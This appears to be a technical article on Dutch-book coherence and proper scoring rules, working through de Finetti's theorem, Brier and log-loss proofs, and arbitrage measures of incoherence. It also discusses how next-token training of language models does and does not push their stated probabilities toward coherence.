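# Proper scoring rules and Dutch-book coherence of language model probabilities

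## Coherent probabilities, bets and scores

A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next after a given text. People also ask such models for probabilities about the world, such as whether it will rain or whether a company will fail. Probability theory restricts how these answers may fit together, and people have long expressed this restriction in terms of bets. If a set of probabilities breaks the rules, someone can bet against it and be certain to win. Developers train language models with a loss that is lowest, on average, when the model's probabilities are right, which gives some reason to expect violations to disappear as training goes on. Finding out whether they do takes both mathematics and experiments.

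### Bets that cannot lose

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% probability to rain tomorrow and, when asked separately, 60% to no rain. Suppose also that the forecaster will trade at those numbers. The forecaster will then buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if it rains for 60 cents, and will do the same for a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry. A bettor sells the forecaster both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the bettor hands back $1 and keeps 20 cents whether or not it rains. If both probabilities had been 40%, the bettor would have bought both tickets for 80 cents and collected $1.

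A Dutch book is a set of bets like this one, made at a forecaster's stated probabilities and certain to lose the forecaster money. Each bet looks fair by those probabilities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out, but the forecaster loses by holding all of them together.

The rules that the forecaster has broken are short. For finitely many events, the axioms of probability are:

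- Every event has a probability between 0 and 1.
- An event that must happen has probability 1.
- If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities.

Either it rains or it doesn't, so the probabilities of rain and no rain must add up to 1. An event also cannot be more probable than a wider event that includes it.

Violations are usually less blatant than 60/60. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked language models how likely a stock's return was to land in various ranges, measured in standard deviations. One particularly incoherent set of answers included probabilities of 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for one between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities add up to 0.7833. Suppose a ticket on each range pays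 one dollar if the return lands there and is priced at the model's probability. A bettor who buys both narrow tickets and sells the wide one makes about 3.3 cents wherever the return lands.

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved a general link between Dutch books and violations of the probability axioms, which *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) states as an equivalence. Given a finite list of events and a stated probability for each, no Dutch book exists against those probabilities if and only if they extend to a probability distribution over the possible outcomes. They extend if a total weight of 1 can be spread over the outcomes so that each stated probability equals the weight of the outcomes in which its event happens. Probabilities that extend in this way are called coherent.

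Coherence is a property of a whole set of probabilities, so checking them two at a time can miss a violation. For example, three committee members will each vote yes or no, and a forecaster gives each pair a 90% chance of disagreeing. Any two of these probabilities are compatible, but all three together are not, because with only two ways to vote, at least one pair must agree. A bettor can sell the forecaster one ticket per pair, at 90 cents each, that pays $1 if the pair disagrees. The bettor collects $2.70 and pays out at most $2.

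How incoherent a set of numbers is can also be put as a quantity. Write pᵢ for the stated probability of event Eᵢ and bᵢ for the bettor's stake on it, negative for a bet against. The bet brings in bᵢ(1 − pᵢ) if the event happens and −bᵢpᵢ if it does not. The guaranteed profit is the most that a bettor can be sure of winning per unit of total stake:

guaranteed profit = the maximum, over all stakes with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1, of the bettor's total winnings in the worst outcome

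A computer finds this maximum by linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints. The maximum is zero exactly when the numbers are coherent. Andrews and Sarkar note that this guaranteed profit also measures a distance, the largest change to any one number in moving to the nearest coherent set. For the 60/60 forecaster, the guaranteed profit is 0.10 (20 cents on two dollars of stake), and the nearest coherent numbers are 50% and 50%. For the committee, it is about 0.23. Adding questions to the list can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it, so the figure for one list can't be compared directly with the figure for a longer one.

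Philosophers have argued for decades over what a Dutch book proves about a person. Someone with incoherent beliefs can refuse to bet, and would make a sure gain if the bookmaker took the opposite side of every bet. If a mathematical statement is true but unproved, any probability below 1 exposes the forecaster to a sure loss, even though 50% may be the sensible answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Most of these objections matter less for language models, because the experiments use the bookmaker's profit to measure incoherence, not to take a model's money. Unproved statements remain a problem, so a test for Dutch books is fair only where the logical relations between the events are clear.

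### Scores

Bets of this kind set a forecaster's numbers against one another. A scoring rule sets them against what happens. It takes a stated probability and an outcome and returns a penalty, lower being better. (Some authors flip the sign.)

The oldest rule in common use is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives an example. A forecaster whose real estimate is 0.6 and who announces 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Announcing 0.65 raises the expected penalty to 0.2425. Calculus confirms that announcing the real estimate minimizes the expected penalty.

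This result depends on squaring the difference. If the penalty is the absolute difference instead, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.48 for announcing 0.6, 0.47 for announcing 0.65, and 0.40 for announcing 1. Under this rule, a forecaster who thinks rain is only slightly more likely than not should claim to be certain of it.

A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. (In the paper by Predd and colleagues, "proper" means strictly proper.) The Brier score and log loss are both strictly proper. Log loss, the rule that matters most for language models, is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, the log loss is 0.105 if that probability was 90%, 4.6 if it was 1%, and infinite if it was zero.

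The proof that log loss is strictly proper takes two lines. Let q(x) be the true probability of outcome x, above zero for every x, and p(x) the stated one. The expected log loss is −Σ q(x) ln p(x) for someone who states p and −Σ q(x) ln q(x) for someone who states q. The first minus the second is

Σ q(x) ln( q(x)/p(x) ) = −Σ q(x) ln( p(x)/q(x) )

≥ −Σ q(x) ( p(x)/q(x) − 1 ) = Σ q(x) − Σ p(x) = 0.

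The inequality holds because ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. So the difference is zero when p and q agree everywhere and positive otherwise.

The quantity on the left of the first line is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the stated distribution from the true one. It is the expected excess log loss from stating p when the truth is q. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, show that every proper rule has a divergence of this sort. For the Brier score of a single event, it is the squared difference between the stated and true probabilities, which is why announcing 0.65 instead of 0.6 raised the expected score by 0.05², or 0.0025. The expected log loss is lowest when p equals q, where it equals the entropy of the true distribution.

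Small errors in a stated probability add little to expected log loss. If the true probability of an event is 0.6, stating 0.65 adds about 0.005 and stating 0.9 adds about 0.31, so an error six times as large adds nearly sixty times as much loss. Training to reduce log loss therefore lowers the loss much more by fixing large errors than by fixing small ones.

### How a language model gets its probabilities

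Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in a document, the model uses the preceding text, called the context, to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The training program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce this loss. The average loss over tokens is the cross-entropy loss of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

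Pretraining on an enormous body of text produces what developers call a base model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributes the intelligence of modern AI mostly to this stage. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that companies compare their models by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average log loss and so carries the same information. Alongside the proposal, OpenAI published measurements of how well its successive base models predict computer code kept out of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads them as evidence that progress in pretraining has not run out. If log loss pushes models towards coherence, developers are still increasing that pressure.

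Models in public use have also gone through post-training, which covers all training after pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples from a chosen domain. In reinforcement learning, they reward desired outputs and penalize undesired ones. They judge outputs by human preferences or, in areas such as mathematics and programming, by checking whether the answer is correct. A reward for good answers is not necessarily a proper scoring rule for probabilities.

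### What a test of coherence tests

An elicited probability is a probability about the world that researchers get from a model in one of two ways. They can ask the model a yes-or-no question and read off the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no" as the next token, usually rescaled to add up to 1. They can also ask the model to write the probability as a number.

The two kinds of probability relate differently to the training loss. Log loss applies directly to token probabilities. When a model writes "70%" in answer to a question about rain, the 70% is itself a piece of text. Pretraining compared the model's probability for the token "70" with what an author had written at that point, and never compared the stated 70% with whether it rained. The rescaling in the first method makes the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to a single question add up to 1 whatever the model has learned, so a test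 of coherence has to use separate questions, such as "Will it rain?" and "Will it stay dry?"

Andrews and Sarkar use the probabilities a model writes in its answers, and in their basic set-up each question goes to a fresh session with no access to the other answers. They treat coherence as a property of the model's responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs in any meaningful sense. Andrews adds that the tester should fix one role for the model, such as a weather forecaster, and compare only responses given in that role, since it is unclear why answers given in different roles should agree.

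Coherent probabilities can also be very inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by 150%, and so gives probability 1 to every event that includes that outcome and 0 to every event that excludes it. These probabilities satisfy all the axioms and nobody can make a Dutch book against them, but the log loss is infinite if any other outcome occurs. An incoherent forecaster can do better. On a dry day, the 60/60 forecaster's two Brier penalties add up to 0.52, while a coherent forecaster who was certain of rain gets 2.

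Calibration is a third property. A forecaster is calibrated if events given 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other number. Calibration does not guarantee coherence either. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to rain and 60% to no rain on each of ten days, and on five of those days also gives 60% to the sun coming up. Fifteen of these 25 forecasts come true, so the calibration is perfect, but a bettor could still have collected 20 cents on each of the ten days. Measuring accuracy or calibration requires knowing the outcomes, whereas testing coherence requires only the answers and the logical relations between the questions, so researchers can test it on events that have not happened yet.

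### The argument from training to coherence

The reasoning that leads from the training loss to a coherent model has five steps.

1. Pretraining reduces average log loss, and log loss is strictly proper. The proof above establishes the second half, and the first describes what developers do. This step needs no more support.
2. Incoherence costs score. For any incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent set with a lower total penalty in every possible outcome, as Predd and colleagues prove for strictly proper rules that are continuous. This is a theorem too, but it is about penalties added up over all the events in the set.
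3. So training removes incoherence. This needs support. The training loss has to act on the probabilities in question, the training text has to favour coherent ones, and the training process has to find the improvement even where the gain is small.
4. So the model gives coherent answers to new questions. This needs support as well, because the questions may look little like the training text and because post-training may have changed how the model answers.
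5. So the model's preferences are coherent, and nobody can run a money pump against it, a series of trades that it accepts one by one and that leaves it with less than it started with. This step needs the most support, since the theorem in step 2 is about probabilities and has no preferences in it.

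## Why incoherent probabilities lose score in every outcome

The second step in the argument from training to coherence is a theorem about lists of events. A forecaster states a probability for each event on the list, and a grader applies a scoring rule to each probability and adds up the penalties. Predd and colleagues prove two things about any rule that is continuous and strictly proper:

- Every incoherent forecast has a coherent rival with a lower total penalty in every possible outcome.
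- No coherent forecast has a rival, coherent or not, that does at least as well in every possible outcome.

In their example, event E cannot happen unless F happens too. A forecaster who gives 0.95 to E and 0.55 to F is incoherent, because E can't be more probable than F. Under the Brier score, the total penalty is 0.205 if both events happen, 1.105 if only F does and 1.205 if neither does. The coherent forecast of 0.6 for E and 0.9 for F has penalties of 0.17, 0.37 and 1.17 in the same three cases. So the forecaster can tell that switching will lower the penalty, knowing only how E and F are related.

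De Finetti, who had linked coherence to bets, also began this line of work, using the squared score. The modern proof relies on a connection between proper rules and distances that was implicit in Savage's 1971 paper on eliciting probabilities. In 1982 Lindley extended de Finetti's result to many other scores, but his version is harder to interpret, because the forecasts that avoid losing score in every outcome are those that become coherent after a certain transformation. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce used a theorem of this kind to argue that people should have coherent beliefs for the sake of accuracy, without appealing to bets.

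### The proof for the Brier score

The Brier case requires only school geometry. A forecast for n events is a point with n coordinates. Each possible outcome is also a point, with a 1 for every event that happens and a 0 for every event that doesn't. The total Brier penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome.

The coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of the outcome points. They form a convex set, meaning the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set.

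Let f be an incoherent forecast, g the coherent forecast closest to it, and v any possible outcome. A small step from g towards v stays inside the coherent set, so it can't end up closer to f than g is:

|f − g − ε(v − g)|² ≥ |f − g|² for every ε between 0 and 1.

Multiplying out, dividing by ε and letting ε shrink to zero gives (f − g)·(v − g) ≤ 0. In other words, the lines from g to f and from g to v meet at a right angle or a wider one. It follows that

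|f − v|² = |f − g|² + |g − v|² − 2(f − g)·(v − g) ≥ |f − g|² + |g − v|².

The left-hand side is the penalty for f in outcome v, and |g − v|² is the penalty for g. Since v can be any outcome, switching from f to g reduces the penalty by at least |f − g|² in every outcome.

The other half of the theorem follows from strict propriety. A coherent forecast comes from some distribution over the outcomes. Under that distribution, every other forecast has a higher expected penalty, and therefore a higher penalty in at least one outcome.

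For other scoring rules, Predd and colleagues replace the squared distance with the rule's own divergence, and an inequality of the same form still holds. For log loss, that divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, summed over the yes-or-no questions.

The 60/60 forecast is the point (0.6, 0.6). Coherent forecasts lie on the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the closest is (0.5, 0.5). Exactly one of the two events happens, so the Brier penalty for 60/60 is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 in either outcome, compared with 0.50 for the coherent forecast. The difference of 0.02 equals the squared distance between the two points, 0.1² + 0.1². Under log loss, the penalties are −ln 0.6 − ln 0.4 = 1.427 and −2 ln 0.5 = 1.386, a difference of about 0.041 nats.

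### From bets to distances

The guaranteed profit always equals the largest change to any one probability needed to reach coherence. For the 60/60 forecaster, this is 0.1. Andrews and Sarkar give a short proof.

Suppose the bettor places stakes bᵢ at the stated probabilities pᵢ. The winnings in the worst outcome equal the lowest expected winnings under any distribution over outcomes, because one distribution puts all its weight on the worst outcome. If a distribution gives event i probability cᵢ, the expected winnings are Σ bᵢ(cᵢ − pᵢ). So the bettor wants the stakes that maximize the minimum of this sum over all coherent c.

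The minimax theorem says that the answer stays the same if the bettor chooses second, after someone has fixed c. That makes the choice easy. With a total stake of 1, the bettor puts all of it on the event where cᵢ and pᵢ differ most, and wins the size of that difference. Hence

guaranteed profit = the minimum, over coherent c, of the largest |cᵢ − pᵢ|.

The limit on stakes determines which distance the sure profit equals. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) recounts De Bona and Finger's 2015 proof that if each bet has its own limit, the sure profit equals the sum of the changes instead of the largest one. With a limit of one unit per bet, the 60/60 forecaster loses 0.2. Dutch-book losses are comparable only when the bettors faced the same kind of limit.

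### From bets to log loss

The other measure uses logarithms. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a market that opens at the forecaster's probabilities. A trader who moves the price of a proposition from p to t gains ln t − ln p if the proposition is true and ln(1 − t) − ln(1 − p) if it is false. This gain is the new price's log score minus the old price's. The logarithmic arbitrage score is the largest total gain the trader can guarantee in every outcome.

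For a proposition and its negation, the answer has a simple formula. Write p and r for the stated probabilities of A and not-A, both strictly between 0 and 1, and suppose the trader moves them to t and 1 − t. The total gain is

2 ln t − ln( p(1 − r) ) if A is true, and

2 ln(1 − t) − ln( (1 − p)r ) if A is false.

Raising t increases the first and lowers the second, so the worse of the two is highest when they are equal. Let a = √(p(1 − r)) and b = √((1 − p)r). The gains are equal at t = a/(a + b), and both are then

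logarithmic arbitrage score = −2 ln(a + b) = −2 ln( √(p(1 − r)) + √((1 − p)r) ).

For 60/60 this gives −2 ln(2√0.24), or 0.041, the same as the saving in log loss found above.

The formula also works for two wordings of one question, with the second answer in place of 1 − r. Paleka and colleagues take answers of 0.7 and 0.4. Replacing both with any single number between 0.529 and 0.576 is sure to gain, and the best choice, 0.555, gains 0.095. (The Brier score would choose the plain average, 0.55.)

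So far this is a story about a trader, and nobody trades against a model during pretraining. But the same number also has a meaning in terms of expected loss. Suppose the true probability of A is some number u. The forecaster's total expected log loss on the two questions exceeds the lowest possible by

u ln(u/p) + (1 − u) ln( (1 − u)/(1 − p) ) + (1 − u) ln( (1 − u)/r ) + u ln( u/(1 − r) ).

Collecting terms and writing t for a/(a + b), as before, turns this into

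2[ u ln(u/t) + (1 − u) ln( (1 − u)/(1 − t) ) ] − 2 ln(a + b).

The part in square brackets is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when u = t and positive otherwise. The excess loss is therefore smallest when the truth is t, where it equals the logarithmic arbitrage score. For the 60/60 forecaster, this minimum is 0.041, reached when the true chance of rain is 50%. If the true chance is 60%, the excess is 0.081, even though one of the two answers is then exactly right.

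Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, define a forecast's incoherence, for any list of events and any proper rule, as its smallest expected excess penalty under any coherent set of true probabilities. The theorem of Predd and colleagues implies that switching to the nearest coherent forecast lowers the penalty by at least that much in every outcome. No forecast can guarantee a larger reduction, because if the nearest coherent forecast gave the true probabilities, no other forecast would have a lower expected penalty.

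The measures can disagree about which of two forecasts is worse:

| Probabilities of A and not-A | Guaranteed profit | Sure saving in Brier score | Logarithmic arbitrage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.100 | 0.02 | 0.041 |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.050 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.005 | 0.057 |

The second and fourth pairs each have a total that differs from 1 by 0.1, and the guaranteed profit is the same for both. The logarithmic score of the fourth is more than five times as high. In that pair A has probability 0.89, so not-A should have 0.11, but the forecaster gave it 0.01. Paleka and colleagues consider it a flaw that earlier measures scored two such pairs the same.

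The third pair matters more for training. From the second row to the third, the error in the total shrinks by a factor of ten and the sure gain in logarithmic score by a factor of about a hundred. For small errors, Hess and Levine give the approximation (p + r − 1)² / ( (1 − p + r)(1 + p − r) ), so halving the error cuts the sure gain to about a quarter. Log loss therefore penalizes the last percentage point of error very little, as it does with other kinds of error.

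### What the theorem assumes

Each of the forecaster's two probabilities is coherent by itself, so the loss is guaranteed only when both scores are added together. If the grader asks only about rain, the forecaster's 0.6 may be exactly right, and the 0.6 for no rain doesn't affect the score.

The grader must also score all the answers against the same outcome. Suppose people ask "Will it rain?" only on days with a 60% chance of rain, and "Will it stay dry?" only on days with a 60% chance of staying dry. A forecaster who knows only which question was asked about the day should answer 60% to both, because those answers have the best expected score under any strictly proper rule. However, a bettor who could place both bets on the same day would make a sure profit.

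Some events may count for more than others, since Predd and colleagues allow a different proper rule for each event. But the weights must be positive and must not depend on the outcome. If the grader counted only the event that came true, the best forecast would assign 100% to both rain and no rain.

The theorem still holds when the questions have fixed weights, but the weights change how much a forecaster saves by becoming coherent. With equal weights, a forecaster who gives 60% to both rain and dry weather can lower their Brier score by 0.02 whatever the weather. If the question about dry weather counts only a hundredth as much as the one about rain, the guaranteed saving falls to about 0.0004. A related question that rarely comes up therefore adds very little incentive to be coherent.

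The theorem takes the set of possible outcomes as given. Dethier (2021), in *Accuracy, probabilism, and the insufficiency of the alethic*, points out that the proof needs every outcome in the set to obey classical logic. This causes no problem for forecasts of rain, but unproved mathematical statements cause the same problem here as they do for Dutch books, because working out which outcome is possible can take more computation than any forecaster has.

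The theorem's remaining condition is continuity, which the Brier score and log loss both satisfy. Predd and colleagues left open whether the theorem holds for discontinuous scoring rules.

### The charge of circularity

Philosophers have mostly used the theorem to argue that a rational person's degrees of belief must be probabilities. Norton (2017), in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, objects that the scoring rule already contains the conclusion. Norton replaces the square in the Brier score with other powers and finds that, with more than two mutually exclusive outcomes, the result fails even for an exponent of 2.01 or 1.99.

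A larger change to the penalty can make an incoherent forecast score better than a coherent one in every outcome. Suppose exactly one of 28 outcomes must happen, and the penalty is the sum of the fourth powers of the errors. Among forecasts that treat the outcomes alike, the best gives each a probability of 1/4, for a total of 7. Its penalty is about 0.42 whichever outcome occurs, compared with 0.86 for the coherent forecast of 1/28 each. The fourth power is consistent with the idea of rewarding closeness to the truth. It is ruled out only by also requiring strict propriety, and a strictly proper rule is by definition one that rewards reporting probabilities.

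Norton reports that Joyce defends the demand on independent grounds. Someone who knows that a die is fair should give each face a probability of 1/6, so an acceptable measure of accuracy must not rule those numbers out in advance. People should also not expect some other set of beliefs to be more accurate than their own. Together these requirements lead to strictly proper rules. Norton replies that this argument gives probabilities a protection it denies to every other kind of belief, and that this protection is enough to settle the matter.

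*Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* (Konek, 2022) builds on work by Schervish, Levinstein and Pettigrew to give a different defence, based on decisions. Suppose carrying an umbrella is worthwhile if the probability of rain is above a threshold that depends on the stakes. For each threshold, a stated probability leads to a choice, which may turn out worse than the best one available. Averaging these losses over many decisions produces a strictly proper scoring rule. If all thresholds count equally, the result is proportional to the Brier score. Log loss comes from giving extra weight to thresholds near 0 or 1, which is consistent with its heavy penalties for confident mistakes.

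This is a better defence than an appeal to what seems natural, because it explains why anyone would care about the score. It probably wouldn't satisfy Norton, because the decision-maker in the calculation weighs rain by x and no rain by 1 − x, and a sceptic about probabilities could object to that as well.

The dispute matters much less for language models. Norton does not object to using proper rules to grade forecasts against frequencies, since frequencies add up in the same way as probabilities. Developers have already chosen log loss, and the question is how that choice affects a model. It doesn't matter here that the rule favours coherent numbers by design. However, Norton's exponents show that a reward can seem to favour accuracy and still favour incoherent answers, so a training method's reward must be checked for propriety before the theorem is applied to it.

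### Getting closer to coherence

No model is likely to become perfectly coherent, so it matters whether reducing incoherence helps. In one sense it always does. Konek considers someone who gives 0.2 to heads and 0.2 to tails. The Brier penalty is 0.68 however the coin lands, and the guaranteed profit against the pair is 0.3. Raising both numbers to 0.21 lowers the penalty to 0.6682 and the guaranteed profit to 0.29. Each further step towards (0.5, 0.5) lowers both again.

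The proof above shows why this works for the Brier score. If the forecaster has covered a fraction λ of the way from f to g, the penalty in outcome v is

(1 − λ)²|f − g|² − 2(1 − λ)(f − g)·(v − g) + |g − v|².

Because (f − g)·(v − g) ≤ 0, the middle term is never negative, so the whole expression falls as λ rises. De Bona and Staffel establish the result for a wider class of measures in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017).

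Making probabilities less incoherent does not always make them more accurate. If a model assigns 0.2 to both heads and tails, raising tails to 0.5 halves the guaranteed profit from a Dutch book, as does raising both to 0.35. But if the coin lands heads, raising only tails increases the Brier penalty from 0.68 to 0.89.

A forecast that is certain to improve on a bad one can still be far from the best available. Joyce supposes that the forecaster knows the coin lands heads 20% of the time. Then moving from (0.2, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.5) is better than moving to (0.35, 0.35), because the expected penalty is 0.41 rather than 0.545. The best forecast is (0.2, 0.8), with an expected penalty of 0.32, but it doesn't beat (0.2, 0.2) in every outcome because it does much worse on heads.

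Training on average log loss rewards a model for moving toward the true frequencies, which can lie in a different direction from the nearest coherent forecast. The true frequencies are coherent, so a model that reaches them is coherent too, but coherence need not improve at every step. Suppose the true chance of rain is 80% and a model starts by answering 50% to both "Will it rain?" and "Will it stay dry?" If training then corrects only the first answer, the expected Brier penalty falls from 0.50 to 0.41, while a bettor's guaranteed profit against the model rises from zero to 0.15.

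Something similar may hold for any reasoner with limited resources. *Accuracy and Coherence*, an essay published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, argues that past a certain point, changes to a person's thinking that make their judgements more accurate often make those judgements less coherent.

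## What next-token training penalizes and what it leaves free

Log loss corrects only the probabilities it scores, which in pretraining are those of the next token. A left-to-right model computes its probabilities for text in a way that makes them coherent even before training, but its answers to questions about the world are not guaranteed to be coherent.

### Bets about text

At each position, the model converts its raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1. The probability of a whole text is the product of the numbers for its tokens:

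P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

When shorter texts are padded with an end marker to a fixed length n, the model's probability for each text is the product of n next-token probabilities. Summing these products over the last token removes the last factor, because the probabilities for that token add up to 1 whatever came before. The same step removes each earlier factor in turn, so the probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1. The probability of an event such as "the fifth word is *rain*" is the sum of the probabilities of the texts in which it occurs. These probabilities meet de Finetti's condition for coherence, so no Dutch book exists against bets on which text the model will produce.

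Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, reach the same conclusion by counting. A vocabulary of two tokens allows four possible two-token texts, and three of their probabilities determine the fourth because all four sum to 1. A left-to-right model supplies exactly three numbers, one for the first token and one for the second token after each possible first, so it has no extra number that could contradict the others. The two counts match for every vocabulary and text length, so the model is coherent in this sense "no matter how it is trained, or even untrained". Post-training preserves this coherence because the model's next-token probabilities still sum to 1.

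### Two questions, two contexts

Suppose someone asks a model "Will it rain tomorrow?" and, in a separate session, "Will it stay dry tomorrow?", and the probability of "yes" is 60% both times. Here is a distribution over four short texts that gives those answers:

| Text | Probability |
|---|---|
| Will it rain tomorrow? Yes | 0.30 |
| Will it rain tomorrow? No | 0.20 |
| Will it stay dry tomorrow? Yes | 0.30 |
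| Will it stay dry tomorrow? No | 0.20 |

The probabilities in the table add up to 1, so no set of bets on the text guarantees a profit. The same would be true for any other pair of probabilities of "yes". A bettor can lock in a profit only when the bets pay out on the weather, because rain rules out a dry day, whereas writing "yes" after one question doesn't rule out writing "yes" after the other. The two questions are different contexts, and nothing in the architecture ties the probability of "yes" in one to its probability in the other.

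Asking both questions in one session doesn't tie together the answers the model gives when asked each one separately. In a shared session, the second answer depends on a longer context that includes the first question and answer. People rarely contradict themselves from one line to the next, so if a model predicts text well, its second answer will probably be consistent with its first. But the probability it gives there is a third one, and the two separate answers can both stay at 60%.

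*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) attributes the gap to the training objective, because log loss never scores the same proposition across two contexts. The paper applies the traders' "law of one price", under which the same asset should cost the same everywhere, to questions. If two wordings mean the same thing, they should get the same probability. Otherwise, a bettor can buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one.

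### The price of incoherence

How much log loss does a model save by giving coherent answers? Write w(c) for the share of training predictions made in context c, q(x | c) for how often token x follows c in the source of the training text, and p(x | c) for the model's probability. The model's average loss exceeds the lowest possible by

excess loss = Σ w(c) × KL( q(· | c) ‖ p(· | c) ),

where the sum runs over contexts and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Each term compares the model with the text in one context. There is no term that compares the model's answer in one context with its answer in another.

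Incoherence can still raise the total. Suppose "Will A happen?" and "Will A fail to happen?" each account for a fraction f of training predictions, and that the answers are always "yes" or "no". Suppose too that the answers in the corpus are coherent, so "yes" follows the first question with frequency u and the second with frequency 1 − u. (Real corpora have authors who disagree, which complicates matters.) If the model's probabilities of "yes" are p and r, the two questions contribute

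f × [ KL(u ‖ p) + KL(1 − u ‖ r) ] ≥ f × logarithmic arbitrage score of (p, r).

The inequality holds for every u, by the earlier result on a question and its negation.

For the pair (0.6, 0.6) that score is 0.041. If each question makes up one in 100 million predictions, incoherence adds at least 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats per token to the loss. Over a trillion tokens, each question would come up 10,000 times and the added loss would total about 400 nats. If a word makes up 1% of the text, a model could lower its total loss by the same amount by reducing its loss on that word by 4 × 10⁻⁸ nats per occurrence.

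The penalty is often even smaller, because people ask some questions much more often than their negations. If people ask "Will A fail to happen?" a hundredth as often as "Will A happen?", the minimum penalty falls to about 8 × 10⁻¹², roughly a fiftieth of its earlier value. If people sometimes reply "probably", f counts only the predictions where the reply is "yes" or "no".

Training can still correct an error that carries a small penalty. When a rare question comes up, training pushes the model's answer, on average, in proportion to the error, just as it does for a common question. A model with spare capacity and enough examples can get both answers right. The small penalty matters when capacity or training time is limited, because almost any other improvement would then reduce the loss more.

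The inequality also gives only a minimum for the excess loss, and coherent mistakes can raise the loss as much as incoherent ones. If the corpus answers to two questions are 50% and 50%, a model that answers 60% and 60% has a total excess loss of 0.041, and so does a model that answers 60% and 40%. A bettor has a guaranteed profit of 0.10 against the first model but no guaranteed profit against the second.

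### Contexts that never occur

If a context c never occurs in training, w(c) is zero, so the model's prediction in that context doesn't affect the loss. Waghmare and Ziegel give a more general theorem for forecasts that depend on a context. Under a strictly proper rule, the expected score is lowest only if the forecast matches the true conditional distribution "almost surely", so the forecast can still be wrong in any set of contexts whose total probability is zero.

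Most questions in a coherence experiment probably don't appear word for word in the training data, so next-token training doesn't directly penalize incoherent answers to them. For example, few people have asked how likely a particular stock's return is to land between −1 and 0 standard deviations next month. If models answer such questions coherently, they must have generalized from other contexts.

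They could do so because a network computes all its answers with the same parameters. Imagine a simple model in which the log-odds of "yes" are

θ + b for "Will A happen?" and −θ + b for "Will A fail to happen?"

Here θ depends on the event, while b is a general lean towards "yes" shared by all questions. The two probabilities of "yes" add up to 1 exactly when b is zero. The 60/60 answers correspond to θ = 0 and b = 0.41. Training on common questions with coherent answers pushes b to zero, which makes the answers coherent for every event, including those that never appear in training. Sharing b also increases the loss from the error. If the lean produces 60/60 answers on a thousand pairs of questions, each as common as the pair in the example above, the added loss is a thousand times as large, 4 × 10⁻⁷ nats per token.

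Now suppose the model has a separate b for each topic. It can reach the same lowest loss on the training text as the previous model, but for a topic that never comes up, b stays at its initial value. Whether a real network behaves more like one model or the other depends on its architecture, its data and how training searches for improvements. The theorem on scoring rules therefore can't show that coherence will spread to new topics, because that depends on how the network generalizes.

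### Conditionals that fit no single distribution

Some language models are not even coherent over strings. A masked language model predicts blanks from the text on both sides, and its conditional probabilities may not all fit one joint distribution. In the example with two tokens and two positions, it gives a probability for the first token given each possible second token, and for the second given each possible first. These four numbers can vary independently, but a distribution over the four possible texts has only three free parameters, because its probabilities must sum to 1.

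Young and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a masked language model from 2019, on sets of four phrases such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs". In any single joint distribution, changing "white" to "brown" multiplies the odds of cats over dogs by the same factor as changing "dogs" to "cats" multiplies the odds of brown over white. This equation involves eight conditional probabilities, so any seven determine the eighth. Over 7,431 sets of phrases, RoBERTa's probability differed from the value implied by the other seven by an average of 0.84 in log-probability for the smaller version and 0.79 for the larger. A difference of 0.8 means one probability is more than twice the other.

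The same work found contradictions in answers as well as in probabilities. UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, can predict the answer to an exam question with different parts masked. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exams, two such predictions for the same question favoured different answers 14% of the time on average.

Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024), in *CONTESTS*, masked two neighbouring words and computed the probability of the original pair twice, once filling in the left word first and once the right. They used news articles published after the models' training data ended, along with benchmark and synthetic texts. Every model they examined gave inconsistent results. Larger masked models were more consistent, but left-to-right models had larger discrepancies than masked models, and these grew with model size.

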